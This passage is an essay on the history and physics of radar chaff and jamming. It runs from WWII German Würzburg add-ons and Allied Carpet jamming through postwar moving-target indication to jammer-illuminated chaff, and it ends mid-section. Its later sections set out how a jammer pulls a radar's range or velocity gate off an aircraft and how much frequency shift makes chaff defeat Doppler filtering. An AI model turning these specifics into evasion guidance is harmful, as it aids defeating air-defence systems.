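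A Doppler test can fail in this way because the foil's echo fluctuates more when there is more foil in a range cell. With enough foil, these fluctuations hide the change that a single aircraft adds.

### The Allied reply: more foil and radio noise

The Allies had little difficulty tripling the foil. The US Eighth Air Force, which bombed Germany from England by day, first dropped chaff on 20 December 1943. According to Price, it used 40 tons in February 1944, 125 in March, 260 in April and 355 in May. Its use tripled between February and March alone, although part of the increase came from larger raids and more units using chaff.

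The Americans also dropped it faster. An officer of the 96th Bomb Group described releasing a bundle about every four seconds from each aircraft in the leading formation, starting four minutes before the target and stopping three minutes after it. That is fifteen times the British rate at Hamburg, which was one bundle a minute. Each American bundle held 3,600 strips, which by the usual formula gives a radar cross-section of about 155 m².

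The other part of the reply was Carpet, a transmitter in the bomber that broadcast random radio noise on the Würzburg's frequencies. On the radar screen the noise looked like moving grass and hid the spike of the aircraft's echo. A small transmitter was enough because the jamming, unlike an echo, travels only one way. Noise also defeated the new tests without imitating an aircraft, since strong enough noise hides an echo's edge, flutter and phase.

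Neither method gave the foil a false speed. The Allies overloaded the radar but left its Doppler test intact. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy describes the Allied answer to all the German devices as "simply more jamming".

Carpet first flew over Germany on 8 October 1943, in 42 of the bombers that attacked Bremen. Technicians tuned the transmitters half a megahertz apart before take-off, so that a formation of 20 aircraft covered the whole band then in use, from 553 to 568 MHz.

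The Germans had expected electronic jamming since early 1942 and ordered a modification called Wismar, which let the Würzburg change frequency. A practised crew could move within a band in less than a minute. Switching to a second band (517–529 MHz) took a mechanic about four minutes. By March 1944 a substantial proportion of the sets had Wismar, and the Allies had to cover 517 to 566 MHz, more than three times the original width, while their formations were getting smaller.

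But Wismar and Würzlaus did not work well together. Whenever the crew changed frequency to escape Carpet, someone had to readjust Würzlaus carefully. This took a considerable time, during which the radar had no Doppler protection against foil. If the crew kept the frequency fixed so that Würzlaus would keep working, Carpet could jam the radar. The Allies used both countermeasures on the same raids, so the Germans could not choose one device to suit each raid. Tastlaus, another member of the Laus family, retuned itself automatically after a change of frequency, but it came late, apparently in November 1944.

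In another German procedure, called Stendal A, the crew stopped measuring distance and used the jamming aircraft's own transmission to find its direction and height. Stendal B used the Würzburg's rotating antenna and lit the screen only when the antenna was at right angles to the jammer's polarisation. Hepcke says this cut the jamming to a tenth. In all, the Germans put about 13 anti-jamming devices into service and had 19 more in development when the war ended.

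American crews responded to the wider frequency band by tuning Carpet in flight. An operator with a search receiver found the strongest Würzburg signals, set a transmitter to each, and retuned it if the radar changed frequency. This "spot" jamming needed fewer transmitters than covering the whole band but required an extra trained crew member. The magazine recommended two or three spot-jamming aircraft in each formation, with pre-tuned transmitters in the other aircraft.

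### What the loss figures can support

The most dramatic figures for spot jamming come from one American bomb group. In July 1944, using chaff and pre-tuned Carpets, it lost 2.55% of its sorties to anti-aircraft fire over defended targets. In August, with spot jamming, it lost 0.4%, and major damage fell from 5.5% to 0.8%.

These figures are weak evidence for spot jamming. They cover one group for two months, with no comparable group that kept the old method, and the magazine doesn't give the number of sorties or the targets. The German position in France collapsed that August, so the raids may have met very different defences. Arthur Bauer, who transcribed the article, doubts the comparison for this reason. The magazine was also promoting the technique to crews, so its editors probably picked a favourable example.

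The first four Carpet raids, in October 1943, allow a better comparison because aircraft with and without the device flew to the same targets on the same days. Price gives the losses:

| Target | Lost with Carpet | Lost without Carpet |
|---|---|---|
| Bremen, 8 October | 1 of 42 | 29 of 327 |
| Gdynia, 9 October | 4 of 52 | 24 of 311 |
| Münster, 10 October | 2 of 40 | 28 of 211 |
| Schweinfurt, 14 October | 7 of 52 | 53 of 217 |
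| Total | 14 of 186 (7.5%) | 134 of 1,066 (12.6%) |

This difference is too large for Carpet alone to explain. German fighters caused about two-thirds of American bomber losses that autumn, and Carpet had no effect on fighters. If that share applied to these raids, even perfect protection from the guns would have lowered the loss rate only from 12.6% to about 8.4%. The aircraft with Carpet did better than that, so chance or their place in the formation must have helped. They all belonged to two bomb groups, and a group that happened to escape the worst fighter attacks would have lost fewer aircraft even without Carpet.

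After the war, American officials questioned German officers and radar crews and concluded that countermeasures had reduced radar-controlled anti-aircraft fire to 25% of its normal effectiveness. Between September 1944 and May 1945, heavy bombers based in England flew 30,000 sorties through cloud against heavily defended targets, and the guns shot down 150 of them. A defence four times as effective would have shot down 600, so the officials calculated that countermeasures had saved about 450 bombers.

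The 25% figure is a judgement based on interviews, and the figure of 450 depends entirely on it. Price calls the publication that announced these results "mainly self-congratulatory". Still, the estimate covers a period when most Würzburgs already had add-ons. Even if the true figure was 40 or 50%, the add-ons had not come close to restoring the radar's performance.

### How each side learned what the other had changed

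British paratroops captured parts of a Würzburg at Bruneval, on the French coast, on 28 February 1942. TRE, Britain's radar laboratory, described them in its *Final Technical Report on the German RDF Equipment Captured at Bruneval*. Some of the report's details are wrong, apparently because prisoners gave false or distorted answers. The loss led the Luftwaffe to expect jamming and order Wismar, well over a year before Carpet was ready.

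The British later tested a complete Würzburg at Farnborough, their centre for aircraft research. Bauer infers from the dates of the circuit drawings that Allied troops had captured it in Italy in September or October 1943. The testers found it fairly easy to operate, even with little training. If Bauer's date is right, the set was captured just as the first Würzlaus units were arriving, so the British may have learned little about those units from it.

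The Allies got a more regular picture from a few B-17 bombers of the 94th Bomb Group, which carried receivers on ordinary raids and recorded the frequencies of the radars tracking them. Every week the Eighth Air Force's headquarters sent its bomber units a chart of the frequencies in use, and technicians retuned the Carpets to match. The Allies could therefore follow every change that Wismar made to the German pattern.

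The same flights could not detect Taunus or Nürnberg. Both devices changed only how the receiver processed the echo, so the radar's transmissions sounded the same with or without them. The Allies had to learn about them from captured equipment and prisoners, which took much longer. In the summer of 1944, prisoners from Normandy said that German crews valued the add-ons, and nearly every late-model small Würzburg around Cherbourg had some of them. By then the first Würzlaus sets had been in service for about nine months. The Allied response had succeeded without this knowledge because more foil and more noise worked against almost any test.

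The Germans could see the effects of chaff and jamming on their screens and could pick up the strips from the ground, but they struggled to find enough engineers to respond. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy estimates that, on average, about half of Germany's high-frequency specialists, some 4,000 people, were working on anti-jamming devices, and that the share reached 90% toward the end of 1944. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Radio Research Lab Developed Countermeasures* (1945) puts the peak at 7,000 people. The number of American engineers designing countermeasures was only about a tenth of the German average. The Luftwaffe offered tax-free prizes totalling 700,000 Reichsmarks for the best solutions to the chaff problem.

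This effort delayed the move to much shorter wavelengths. In early 1943 the Germans recovered a British radar with a wavelength of about 9 cm from a bomber that had crashed near Rotterdam. *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) describes how they recognised its importance at once. A committee with far-reaching powers first met on 22 February. When the war in Europe ended more than two years later, the Germans had about 100 of their own 9 cm radars, called Berlin, in operation.

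## Moving-target indication and pulse-Doppler radar after 1945

Telefunken's K-Laus removed foil echoes by subtracting a delayed copy of the signal, but it came too late to matter in the war. British and American laboratories were working on the same idea, called moving-target indication (MTI). The radar cancels every echo that does not change from one pulse to the next and displays what is left. Page (1945), in *A Study of Radar Anti-Clutter Devices for Naval Use*, compared the available methods for the US Navy and judged MTI the closest to a complete solution for ships searching for aircraft. MTI cleans up the whole picture while the antenna turns at its normal speed, whereas an operator judging each echo by eye or ear, as with Würzlaus, can check only one small area at a time.

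### Subtracting one echo from the next

An MTI radar compares the phase of each echo with a steady reference oscillator. If the target moves at a constant speed toward the radar, the result rises and falls at the Doppler frequency *f*:

*A* cos(2π*ft*)

Here *A* is the strength (amplitude) of the echo and *t* is the time. The next pulse follows after an interval *T*, which is one divided by the pulse rate. The radar stores the first result and subtracts the second from it:

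*A* cos(2π*ft*) − *A* cos(2π*f*(*t* + *T*)) = 2*A* sin(π*fT*) × sin(2π*f*(*t* + *T*/2))

The last factor only makes the output oscillate at the Doppler frequency. The size of the output depends on the rest, so the canceller multiplies the amplitude of an echo by

2 |sin(π*fT*)|

This is zero for an echo with no Doppler shift. The table applies the formula to a small Würzburg, which had a wavelength of 53.6 cm and sent 3,750 pulses a second.

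| Object | Doppler shift | Amplitude multiplied by | Power multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil drifting toward the radar at 10 m/s | 37 Hz | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Foil drifting toward the radar at 30 m/s | 112 Hz | 0.19 | 0.035 |
| Bomber closing at 50 m/s | 187 Hz | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Bomber closing at 100 m/s | 373 Hz | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The bomber at 100 m/s comes through about ten times as strongly in amplitude as foil in a 10 m/s wind, and about 100 times as strongly in power. That is a difference of 20 dB (decibels, a logarithmic scale on which every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power).

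At Hamburg, a typical range cell on the bombers' route contained foil with a radar cross-section of about 860 m² and a bomber with one of 86 m², and no threshold could separate their echoes. In a 10 m/s wind, this canceller would have reduced the foil's effective cross-section to 3.4 m² and the bomber's to 33 m², making the bomber's echo ten times as strong as the foil's instead of a tenth as strong. In a 30 m/s wind, the foil's effective cross-section would still have been 30 m², about the same as the bomber's.

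Subtracting one echo from the next raises the noise even without foil. The random noise in each echo is independent, so the noise powers add and the noise amplitude grows by a factor of √2. *Radar System Engineering*, part of the MIT Radiation Laboratory's series on its wartime work, includes this increase when calculating how MTI affects weak signals. For the bomber at 100 m/s, the two effects together lower the signal-to-noise ratio by about 7 dB. Echo power falls with the fourth power of range, so this would cut the range of a noise-limited radar by about a third.

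Storing an echo for a few ten-thousandths of a second was hard in 1945. The early cancellers turned the signal into sound, which travels through mercury about 200,000 times more slowly than radio waves through air. A crystal at one end of a mercury column produced the sound, and the delayed signal came out at the other end. Delaying an echo by a Würzburg's 267-microsecond interval would have taken about 39 cm of mercury.

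Clark (2000), in *Early Advances in Radar Technology for Aircraft Detection*, recalls using such lines at MIT in the early 1950s. When carefully adjusted, they cancelled stationary echoes sharply, but temperature changes soon spoiled the match between the two signals. Clark's colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory later replaced the mercury with a slab of fused quartz, in which the sound followed a folded path. This version consistently reduced stationary echoes by 37 dB, to about 1/5,000 of their original power.

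The phase reference also had to be very steady, because an error of one degree between pulses leaves about 1.7% of a stationary echo's amplitude uncancelled. A magnetron, the usual source of microwave pulses, starts each pulse at a random phase. The Radiation Laboratory stopped the reference oscillator before each pulse and used a sample of the pulse to restart it in step, whereas Würzlaus forced the transmitter into step with the oscillator. In the 1950s, designers of new radars increasingly chose klystrons, which amplify the signal of a stable oscillator and so keep its phase from pulse to pulse.

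Even with better electronics, the echo from a stationary object such as a water tower grows and then fades as the beam sweeps past. *Radar System Engineering* calculates the effect for a radar with a one-degree beam that turns six times a minute and sends 1,000 pulses a second. Only 28 pulses reach the tower during a sweep, and successive echoes differ by up to 5%. Turning the antenna more slowly would reduce the difference, but the operator would wait longer for each update. Page reported that American laboratories generally agreed that a careful design could detect a moving target 20 to 30 dB weaker than the stationary echoes around it.

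### Sorting echoes into speed bands

A canceller needs only two pulses, whereas a pulse-Doppler radar collects a longer run of echoes from each range cell and sorts them by Doppler shift with a bank of filters.

Suppose a Würzburg had such a bank and used ten pulses at a time. The phase of the bomber's echo turns by 36 degrees between pulses. One filter turns the second echo back by 36 degrees, the third by 72 and so on, then adds all ten. The bomber's echoes now line up and add up to ten times a single echo. The same operation spreads the echoes of motionless foil evenly around a full circle, so they add up to zero. Nine other filters use other angles, and together the ten divide the Doppler range into bands 375 Hz, or about 100 m/s, wide.

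Some of the echo from foil drifting at 10 m/s remains in the bomber's band. The foil's ten echoes add to about 1.1 and the bomber's to 10, a ratio hardly better than the canceller's. But noise adds at random, to only about 3.2 times its level in one echo, so the bomber gains 10 dB against noise, whereas with the canceller it lost 7 dB. A longer run of pulses also narrows the bands. With 100 pulses, which take 27 milliseconds, each band covers 10 m/s.

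The filter bank also solves the problem that made every threshold fail at Hamburg. Each band can have its own threshold, so strong echoes from foil in the slow bands no longer force the radar to reject weaker echoes in the fast ones.

Engineers understood this well before they could build it cheaply. Clark describes a 1950s experiment that stored only whether each echo was positive or negative and looked for repeating patterns. It worked for a few range cells, but each stored digit needed its own vacuum-tube circuit, which ruled out a full-sized version. Another design wrote the echoes as electric charge on the face of a storage tube and read them out in a different order. Those tubes could not handle a wide enough range of signal strengths, and nobody developed them further.

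By 1980 digital electronics had made filter banks practical. Anderson (1980) describes the Moving Target Detector, a processor with eight filters that each combine eight pulses. Seven of the filters cover moving targets. The eighth includes zero speed, and the processor compares its output with a map of the average ground echo at each place. An aircraft with no Doppler shift can therefore still show up if it reflects more than the ground there normally does. The map would help little against chaff, because a new cloud also reflects more than the ground normally does.

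### Blind speeds and unambiguous range

The canceller's response returns to zero whenever the Doppler shift is a whole multiple of the pulse rate. At those speeds the target moves exactly half a wavelength between pulses, or a whole multiple of that. The path out and back changes by whole wavelengths, the phase looks the same every time, and the radar treats the aircraft as stationary. Engineers call these blind speeds:

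blind speed = *n* × wavelength × pulse rate / 2, for *n* = 1, 2, 3 …

Raising the pulse rate moves the first blind speed above the speed of any aircraft, but it also shortens the range that the radar can measure without ambiguity. An echo that returns after the next pulse has left looks like a nearby echo of that next pulse. With 20,000 pulses a second, an aircraft at 20 km appears to be at 5 km. The limit is

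unambiguous range = speed of light / (2 × pulse rate)

| Radar | Wavelength | Pulses per second | First blind speed | Unambiguous range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Würzburg | 53.6 cm | 3,750 | 1,005 m/s | 40 km |
| Naval search radar recommended by Page | 75 cm | 600 | 225 m/s | 250 km |
| Microwave example in *Radar System Engineering* | 9.2 cm | 2,000 | 92 m/s | 75 km |
| 3 cm radar, low pulse rate | 3 cm | 1,000 | 15 m/s | 150 km |
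| 3 cm radar, high pulse rate | 3 cm | 20,000 | 300 m/s | 7.5 km |

The Würzburg avoided both blind speeds and ambiguous distances because it worked at short range and a fairly long wavelength. A 3 cm radar has to accept one or the other. At 1,000 pulses a second it has a blind speed every 15 m/s, and at 20,000 it can measure distance directly only out to 7.5 km.

This is because the pulse rate cancels when the two formulas are multiplied. The product of blind speed and unambiguous range is the wavelength times the speed of light, divided by four, so only a longer wavelength improves both. Page therefore advised the Navy to concentrate on its 200 and 400 MHz radars, whose wavelengths are 150 and 75 cm, instead of the newer microwave sets.

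A longer wavelength requires a wider antenna to form an equally narrow beam. Ward and Naka (2000), in *Long-Range UHF Radars for Ground Control of Airborne Interceptors*, describe a radar that Lincoln Laboratory built in 1955 on Jug Handle Hill in Maine. It operated near 425 MHz with an antenna 120 feet wide. The Air Force's standard 1,300 MHz radar formed the same 1.5-degree beam with a 40-foot antenna. The larger antenna's first bearings wore out, which put the radar out of action for several months. The longer wavelength also makes each half-wave strip of chaff reflect about nine times as much.

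Page rejected the view that blind speeds affect too narrow a range of speeds to matter. To filter out drifting chaff, clouds and waves, the radar must reject a band of speeds around zero, called the Doppler notch, and the same notch appears around every blind speed. Page's example treats anything slower than 35 knots (18 m/s) as clutter, or unwanted echoes, which leaves a gap 70 knots wide around each blind speed. For a 3 cm radar sending 1,000 pulses a second, a notch extending only 5 m/s to either side would remove two-thirds of all speeds.

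A radar can relax the tradeoff by alternating between pulse rates, so that an aircraft invisible at one rate appears at the other. At a wavelength of 3 cm, 1,000 pulses a second gives blind speeds at multiples of 15 m/s and 1,200 gives multiples of 18 m/s, so only multiples of 90 m/s are blind at both. The Federation of American Scientists' chapter adds that random changes in the pulse rate also hamper deception, because a jammer can no longer predict the next pulse. Varying the pulse rate complicates the canceller's timing.

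Switching between pulse rates can also resolve ambiguous ranges. An echo that appears at 5 km with 20,000 pulses a second could come from 5, 12.5 or 20 km, or farther. If the same echo appears at 1.25 km with 16,000 pulses a second, it could come from 1.25, 10.6 or 20 km, or farther. The shortest distance that fits both readings is 20 km. The radar has to spend time at each rate, and several aircraft in the same beam can produce false matches.

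Page also considered sending pulses in closely spaced pairs. For a 10 cm radar, the two pulses would be about 220 microseconds apart, which puts the first blind speed at 227 m/s, but the radar would send only 600 pairs a second. Cancellation would work at ranges up to about 20 miles. Beyond that, the radar would operate normally but without protection against chaff or clutter.

### Chaff that moves with the wind

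A notch fixed at zero speed removes echoes from buildings better than echoes from chaff, because chaff drifts with the wind. *Radar System Engineering* describes a similar problem with rain, in which a storm cloud approaches a 9.2 cm radar at 30 mph (13 m/s) and the canceller's response is only 7 dB below the maximum. If the cloud as a whole had been stationary, the motion of the drops inside it would have left an echo 17 dB below the maximum. The cloud's overall drift therefore reduced cancellation more than the motion within it did, and the same is true of chaff in a steady wind.

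The remedy is to move the notch to the cloud's average speed, as the German Windlaus had done for the Würzburg. If foil approaches a small Würzburg at 30 m/s, shifting the notch by 112 Hz cancels it. A bomber closing at 100 m/s is still 261 Hz from the notch and keeps 0.43 of its amplitude. But the ground is now 112 Hz from the notch and keeps 0.19 of its amplitude. One movable notch cannot remove the foil and the ground behind it at the same time. A second notch would solve this, but the radar would then lose aircraft at a second range of speeds.

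Lincoln Laboratory developed an automatic version for airborne radars, for which everything on the surface seems to move. The apparent speed of the sea changes as the antenna turns, so a fixed correction fails. The system, called TACCAR (Time-Averaged Clutter-Coherent Airborne Radar), moved the notch to follow the speed of the sea surface relative to the aircraft. Skolnik (2000), in *Radar and MIT Lincoln Laboratory*, notes that the US Navy's airborne early-warning radar still used the technique more than four decades after its invention in the 1950s.

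Ward and Naka write that their laboratory then applied TACCAR to chaff. To a ground radar, a chaff cloud in a constant wind looks much like the sea does to an airborne radar, since both have one overall speed that the radar can follow. Engineers built SNIFCAN, short for sliding-notch IF canceler. IF, or intermediate frequency, is the lower frequency to which a receiver converts an echo before processing it. They tested the device at Boston Hill, an experimental radar in Massachusetts that reached full operation in late 1959. Ward and Naka give no figures for its performance.

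Even a notch set to exactly the right speed does not remove the whole echo, because the strips move at different speeds. Clark lists two causes, turbulence and wind shear (a change of wind with height or place). A strip moving 1 m/s faster than the average would leave only 0.6% of its echo's amplitude on the small Würzburg, but 42% on a 3 cm radar with 1,000 pulses a second.

Wind shear matters most at long range, where the beam is tall. A beam two degrees high covers about 1,750 m of altitude at 50 km. If the wind toward the radar changes by 4 m/s per kilometre of height, the foil filling that beam has velocities toward the radar spread over about 7 m/s. The radar can widen its notch to cover this spread, but then it loses more slow or crossing aircraft. Clark's group measured the Doppler spectra of rain and chaff with a 10 cm radar and found that both varied greatly with the wind. Either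 could overlap the Doppler shifts expected from aircraft.

Lincoln Laboratory also tried a method that did not depend on the cloud's speed. Each time the radar changes frequency, the echoes from the foil strips add up to a different, random total, while much of an aircraft's echo stays steady. Averaging many pulses smooths out the foil's echo and makes the aircraft stand out. Changing frequency also made the radar harder to jam, as Wismar had done for the Würzburgs.

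This method needs many pulses when the foil is dense. At Hamburg, the bomber added 10% to the foil's echo, which had fluctuations about as large as its average. Averaging 900 independent echoes would reduce the fluctuations to a third of the bomber's contribution. The search radars Clark describes received perhaps a dozen or more echoes from a target on each sweep.

Changing frequency after every pulse also disrupts cancellation, which has to compare two pulses of the same frequency. Clark's group combined the methods by changing frequency after each pair of pulses. The pulses in each pair were close together, so the first blind speed was high, and averaging over many pairs smoothed out the rain and chaff echoes that the canceller had missed. Clark calls the system as successful as any they tried. They could not test it for long because its frequency changes interfered with nearby radars,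 whose operators objected.

### Flying across the beam

No notch position works for every course an aircraft can fly. A notch centred on zero Doppler shift filters out an aircraft flying across the beam, however fast it is going.

The faster an aircraft flies, the narrower the range of courses on which the notch hides it. A notch that extends to 18 m/s on either side of zero hides a bomber flying at 100 m/s when its course is within about 10 degrees of a right angle to the beam. For a jet flying at 250 m/s, the limit is about 4 degrees. If aircraft flew in random directions, this notch would hide about 12% of the bombers and 5% of the jets at any moment.

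A jet flying straight past a radar at a distance of 30 km stays in the notch for only about 17 seconds before its motion away from the radar makes it detectable again. To stay hidden, the pilot has to keep turning, in effect circling the radar, and so gets no closer to it. A second radar in a different place can usually detect the jet, because the jet will be moving toward or away from that radar.

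The manoeuvre works best together with chaff. In clear air, a ground radar can turn off its canceller and show the aircraft as an ordinary echo, but if there is foil in the same cell, this brings back the foil's echo too. EMSOPEDIA's *Chaffs*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of electronic warfare, describes pilots reducing their speed toward or away from a radar as they release chaff. The radar loses the aircraft in the notch and may follow the foil instead.

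### Did chaff or clutter drive the change?

In Germany, chaff clearly came first, because engineers developed Würzlaus in response to it. The American evidence is more mixed.

Page's survey is valuable because it was written before the end of the war, so memory and later uses of the technology could not have coloured it. It lists ground clutter, Window, sea clutter and cloud clutter together as causes of trouble. The Naval Research Laboratory had also tested a Doppler add-on against real foil, using the Mark 4 and Mark 12 radars that aimed ships' guns. With it, operators could follow aircraft through Window and ground clutter when they could not on the normal screen.

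That add-on used the foil or ground echo as its reference, so it needed no steady phase reference. When an aircraft and a patch of foil are in the same cell, their echoes move in and out of step, and the combined echo pulsates at a rate equal to the difference between their Doppler shifts. The operator heard this as a tone. A steady wind had little effect because the tone depended on the aircraft's speed relative to the foil. But the aircraft vanished from this channel as soon as it left the foil, and listening to one range at a time was too slow for searching. Page considered the method a stopgap for radars that aimed guns.

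For the larger task of searching the sky, the sources mostly emphasize clutter. *Radar System Engineering* lists three objectives for a ground radar with MTI: detecting moving targets among stationary echoes, detecting them in clear air, and canceling unwanted moving objects "such as clouds". Chaff would fit under the third objective, but the book's example is clouds.

Air defence in the 1950s made ground clutter a much more urgent problem. The United States feared Soviet nuclear bombers, which could fly low to stay beneath the horizon of the long-range radars. Lincoln Laboratory's test network in New England filled the gaps with small radars. Clark explains that a radar searching for low aircraft inevitably illuminates the ground. The network sent its detections to a computer over telephone lines, and false detections could overload both the lines and the computer. Operators deleted the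 areas with the worst clutter from the radar's coverage. Ward and Naka call the share of coverage lost this way "unacceptably large" and blame mountains, buildings, rain and flocks of birds.

The designers of Sentinel, a radar for the chain of warning stations across the Arctic, chose 500 pulses a second to help reject migrating birds, according to a sidebar by the radar engineer Edwin Key in Clark's article. That rate limited the unambiguous range to about 300 km, which was enough for a radar meant only to raise the alarm. Large ice floes off Greenland still sometimes produced more clutter than the Doppler filters could remove.

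Chaff did drive some specific projects. Ward and Naka write that the Americans had no doubt the Soviet Union would use radar countermeasures, because it was already jamming Western radio broadcasts. Lincoln Laboratory designed Boston Hill to develop defences against jamming and chaff. One result was SNIFCAN, but it adapted TACCAR, which engineers had invented to deal with radar echoes from the sea. Muehe and Labitt's *Displaced-Phase-Center Antenna Technique* likewise traces the airborne radar work of the 1950s to the need for early warning of nuclear bombers, using radars that had to cope with clutter.

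Clark, Ward and Naka were recalling work from about forty years earlier, in the journal of their own laboratory, whose main task was continental air defence. Engineers who designed radars for warships or fighters may have thought more about chaff. However, the Federation of American Scientists' chapter supports Clark, Ward and Naka's account. According to the chapter, Doppler radars were "not designed specifically" to defeat countermeasures, although they resist them well, and pulse-Doppler radars were developed to track fast, low-flying aircraft over ground clutter.

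Most likely, chaff hastened the first Doppler devices and led to several later refinements, while clutter made coherent radar worth its cost for everyday use. The Americans would have needed MTI to find low-flying bombers even if chaff had never been used. But if clutter had not been a problem, they might have settled for add-ons to existing radars, as the Germans did, or started serious work only when a new enemy began dropping chaff.

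This affected the contest with chaff because clutter is present every day. A radar crew that never meets chaff in peacetime can still test its canceller by pointing the antenna at a hill. Each improvement against rain and sea clutter also made the radar better against chaff, without extra work. According to GlobalSpec's *Introduction to Airborne Radar, Second Edition*, MTI rejects chaff just as it rejects weather clutter.

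The problems of ground clutter and chaff overlap only partly. Hills don't move, so a radar can map them, and they leave gaps where it can follow an aircraft. Clark's group once sent a medium bomber over what looked like the worst clutter at any of their sites and had trouble finding a place where the bomber disappeared for more than a sweep or two. But an enemy can put chaff wherever its aircraft need cover and can leave fewer gaps.

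### The corridors of 1972

Chaff remained in use after MTI became common. Aircraft flying ahead of a bomber raid can release it steadily, so that the clouds overlap and form a corridor. According to the Navy chapter, a radar to the side of the corridor has difficulty tracking aircraft inside it, but a radar pointed along it from the front can set its range gate to the nearest echo and track the leading aircraft, which has no chaff ahead of it.

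In December 1972, during the Linebacker II campaign, American F-4 fighters laid corridors of chaff for B-52s attacking Hanoi and Haiphong. North Vietnamese missiles shot down 15 B-52s in about 730 sorties, a loss rate of 2%. Six of the losses came on the night of 20 December, when winds of around 100 knots had blown the corridors away from the bombers' routes. Chaff drifts about 3 km a minute in such a wind, so a corridor laid ten minutes too early is some 30 km out of place.

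From 26 December the Americans spread chaff over wider areas, which made its exact position less important. They lost only four more B-52s in the last four nights. The change in chaff does not fully explain the lower losses, because the planners also sent the bombers in from several directions within about fifteen minutes, and the defenders may have been running short of missiles. The bombers also used electronic jamming throughout the campaign, so the overall loss rate does not measure how much chaff protected them.

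Strong wind carries a chaff corridor away from the aircraft it is meant to hide, but it also helps the foil get through a radar's moving-target filter by making it move faster. If a 51 m/s wind blows the foil straight toward a radar whose fixed notch rejects only echoes slower than 18 m/s, the radar displays the foil as a moving target.

### What chaff can still do

Slow-moving ships gain the most from ordinary chaff. EMSOPEDIA describes three ways they can use it. A ship can fire rockets to place decoy clouds up to 2 km away before an approaching missile has chosen a target. It can also jam the missile's range measurement and use a cloud about 1 km away to draw the missile aside. At the last moment, it can produce a large cloud 100 to 400 m away and steer clear of it.

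The third method exploits missiles that aim at the centre of the combined echo from the ship and the chaff cloud. If the cloud is 200 m from the ship and reflects three times as strongly, the centre lies 150 m from the ship. As the ship moves away, the missile follows the stronger echo. The cloud has to grow to full size within a few seconds and reflect more strongly than the ship, which is a very large target.

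Chaff can still hide aircraft from a radar that has no Doppler processing. Against one that has it, adding more foil works much less well than it did against Würzlaus, where tripling the amount was enough. If a canceller reduces a stationary echo by 37 dB, it would take about 5,000 times as much motionless foil to produce the same echo as without the canceller. Real foil drifts and spreads, so the true factor is smaller, but the amount needed can still be far more than a few aircraft could carry.

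Chaff also has a brief advantage just after release. Ward and Naka note that a fresh bundle looks like a single strong target until the strips slow down and scatter. Until then, it keeps some of the aircraft's speed, and a missile's radar may have to select between the bundle and the aircraft. GlobalSpec adds that even with MTI, chaff at least disturbs the tracking of an approaching missile. A pilot can prolong the confusion by turning across the beam, but an aircraft that keeps heading toward a Doppler radar soon stands out from its chaff unless it can give the cloud a false speed.

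## Illuminated chaff: giving a drifting cloud the Doppler shift of an aircraft

An aircraft can give chaff a false speed by picking up the radar's signal, shifting its frequency slightly and transmitting it at the cloud. The strips scatter the signal in all directions, and the part that reaches the radar has the Doppler shift of a fast aircraft but comes from the direction of the cloud. Engineers also call illuminated chaff JAFF (jammer-illuminated chaff) or CHILL (chaff illumination).

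The method suits an aircraft that a radar is already tracking, usually to guide a missile. According to EMSOPEDIA, it aims to make the missile's own radar track the signal reflected from a new chaff cloud instead of the aircraft's echo. The clouds are small compared with the corridors of 1972. A self-protection cartridge holds 100 to 150 g of chaff, and an aircraft normally carries at least two modules of 30 cartridges.

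### Pulling the radar's gates off the aircraft

A radar tracking one target accepts only echoes that arrive within a short window of time, called the range gate, around when the target's next echo is due. A Doppler radar can also use a velocity gate, a narrow band of frequencies around the target's Doppler shift. Both gates follow the target automatically, and a jammer can exploit this.

Masters (1981), in *Electronic Warfare Systems Test and Evaluation*, a textbook for US Navy test pilots, describes how a jammer pulls a radar's gate off an aircraft. In range-gate pull-off, the jammer first returns a stronger copy of the radar's pulse at the same time as the aircraft's echo. It then delays each copy a little more than the last, and the gate follows the stronger signal. A delay of 10 microseconds puts the apparent target 1.5 km behind the aircraft. The radar loses its lock, and the crew has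 to track by hand, usually with larger errors. Velocity-gate pull-off works the same way, but the jammer gradually changes the frequency of the copies instead of their delay.

The jammer can't move a gate arbitrarily fast if the radar limits the acceleration it will track, which Masters lists among the counter-countermeasures. A fighter in a 9 g turn changes its velocity by about 88 m/s every second, so a radar with its limit set at 9 g could reject a target that appeared to slow from 250 to 10 m/s in less than 2.7 seconds.

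Pull-off also leaves the direction of the signal unchanged, so a missile that has lost the target's range or speed may still fly toward the aircraft. Chaff adds a false direction, because the jammer can pull the velocity gate down to the cloud's speed and then switch off, leaving the gate on the chaff. But a radar that discards everything in its Doppler notch will not track anything as slow as ordinary chaff. Illuminated chaff avoids the notch by raising the cloud's apparent speed to the aircraft's.

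### How much frequency to add

Suppose that an aircraft flies straight toward a 3 cm radar at 250 m/s, with a motionless cloud behind it. On a one-way path between the aircraft and a stationary object, the frequency changes by the speed divided by the wavelength:

250 m/s / 0.03 m ≈ 8.3 kHz

The aircraft is approaching the radar, so it receives the radar's signal 8.3 kHz above the transmitted frequency. It is also moving away from the cloud behind it, so a signal that it repeats toward the cloud arrives 8.3 kHz lower than it was sent. The two shifts cancel, so the cloud reflects the original frequency and the radar discards the echo as a stationary object.

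The aircraft's own echo arrives 16.7 kHz above the original frequency, because it gains 8.3 kHz in each direction. The jammer therefore has to add 16.7 kHz before it transmits. It can do this by steadily advancing the signal's phase by one full cycle every 60 microseconds.

In a tail chase, the radar is behind the aircraft, on the same side as the cloud. The signal loses 8.3 kHz on its way to the aircraft and another 8.3 kHz on its way back to the cloud. The aircraft's own echo loses the same total, so the jammer can repeat the signal unchanged. The table gives the corrections for a ground radar and a cloud directly behind the aircraft.

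| Aircraft's course | Shift of the aircraft's echo | Shift of the cloud's echo with plain repetition | Shift to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight toward the radar | +16.7 kHz | 0 | 16.7 kHz |
| Toward the radar, 45° off the line | +11.8 kHz | −2.4 kHz | 14.2 kHz |
| Across the beam | 0 | −8.3 kHz | 8.3 kHz |
| Straight away from the radar | −16.7 kHz | −16.7 kHz | 0 |

Wind carries the aircraft and the cloud equally, so calculating the correction requires only the aircraft's airspeed and the direction of the radar. If the radar is on a missile, the missile's speed adds almost the same shift to both echoes, so the correction still works.

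### Why the transmitter can give the aircraft away

The short distance to the cloud makes the method affordable. A radar's signal has to spread over the whole distance *R* to reach the aircraft, while the jammer's signal spreads only over the distance *d* to the cloud. Both then travel back to the radar over almost the same path. The radar equation gives the ratio of the two signals:

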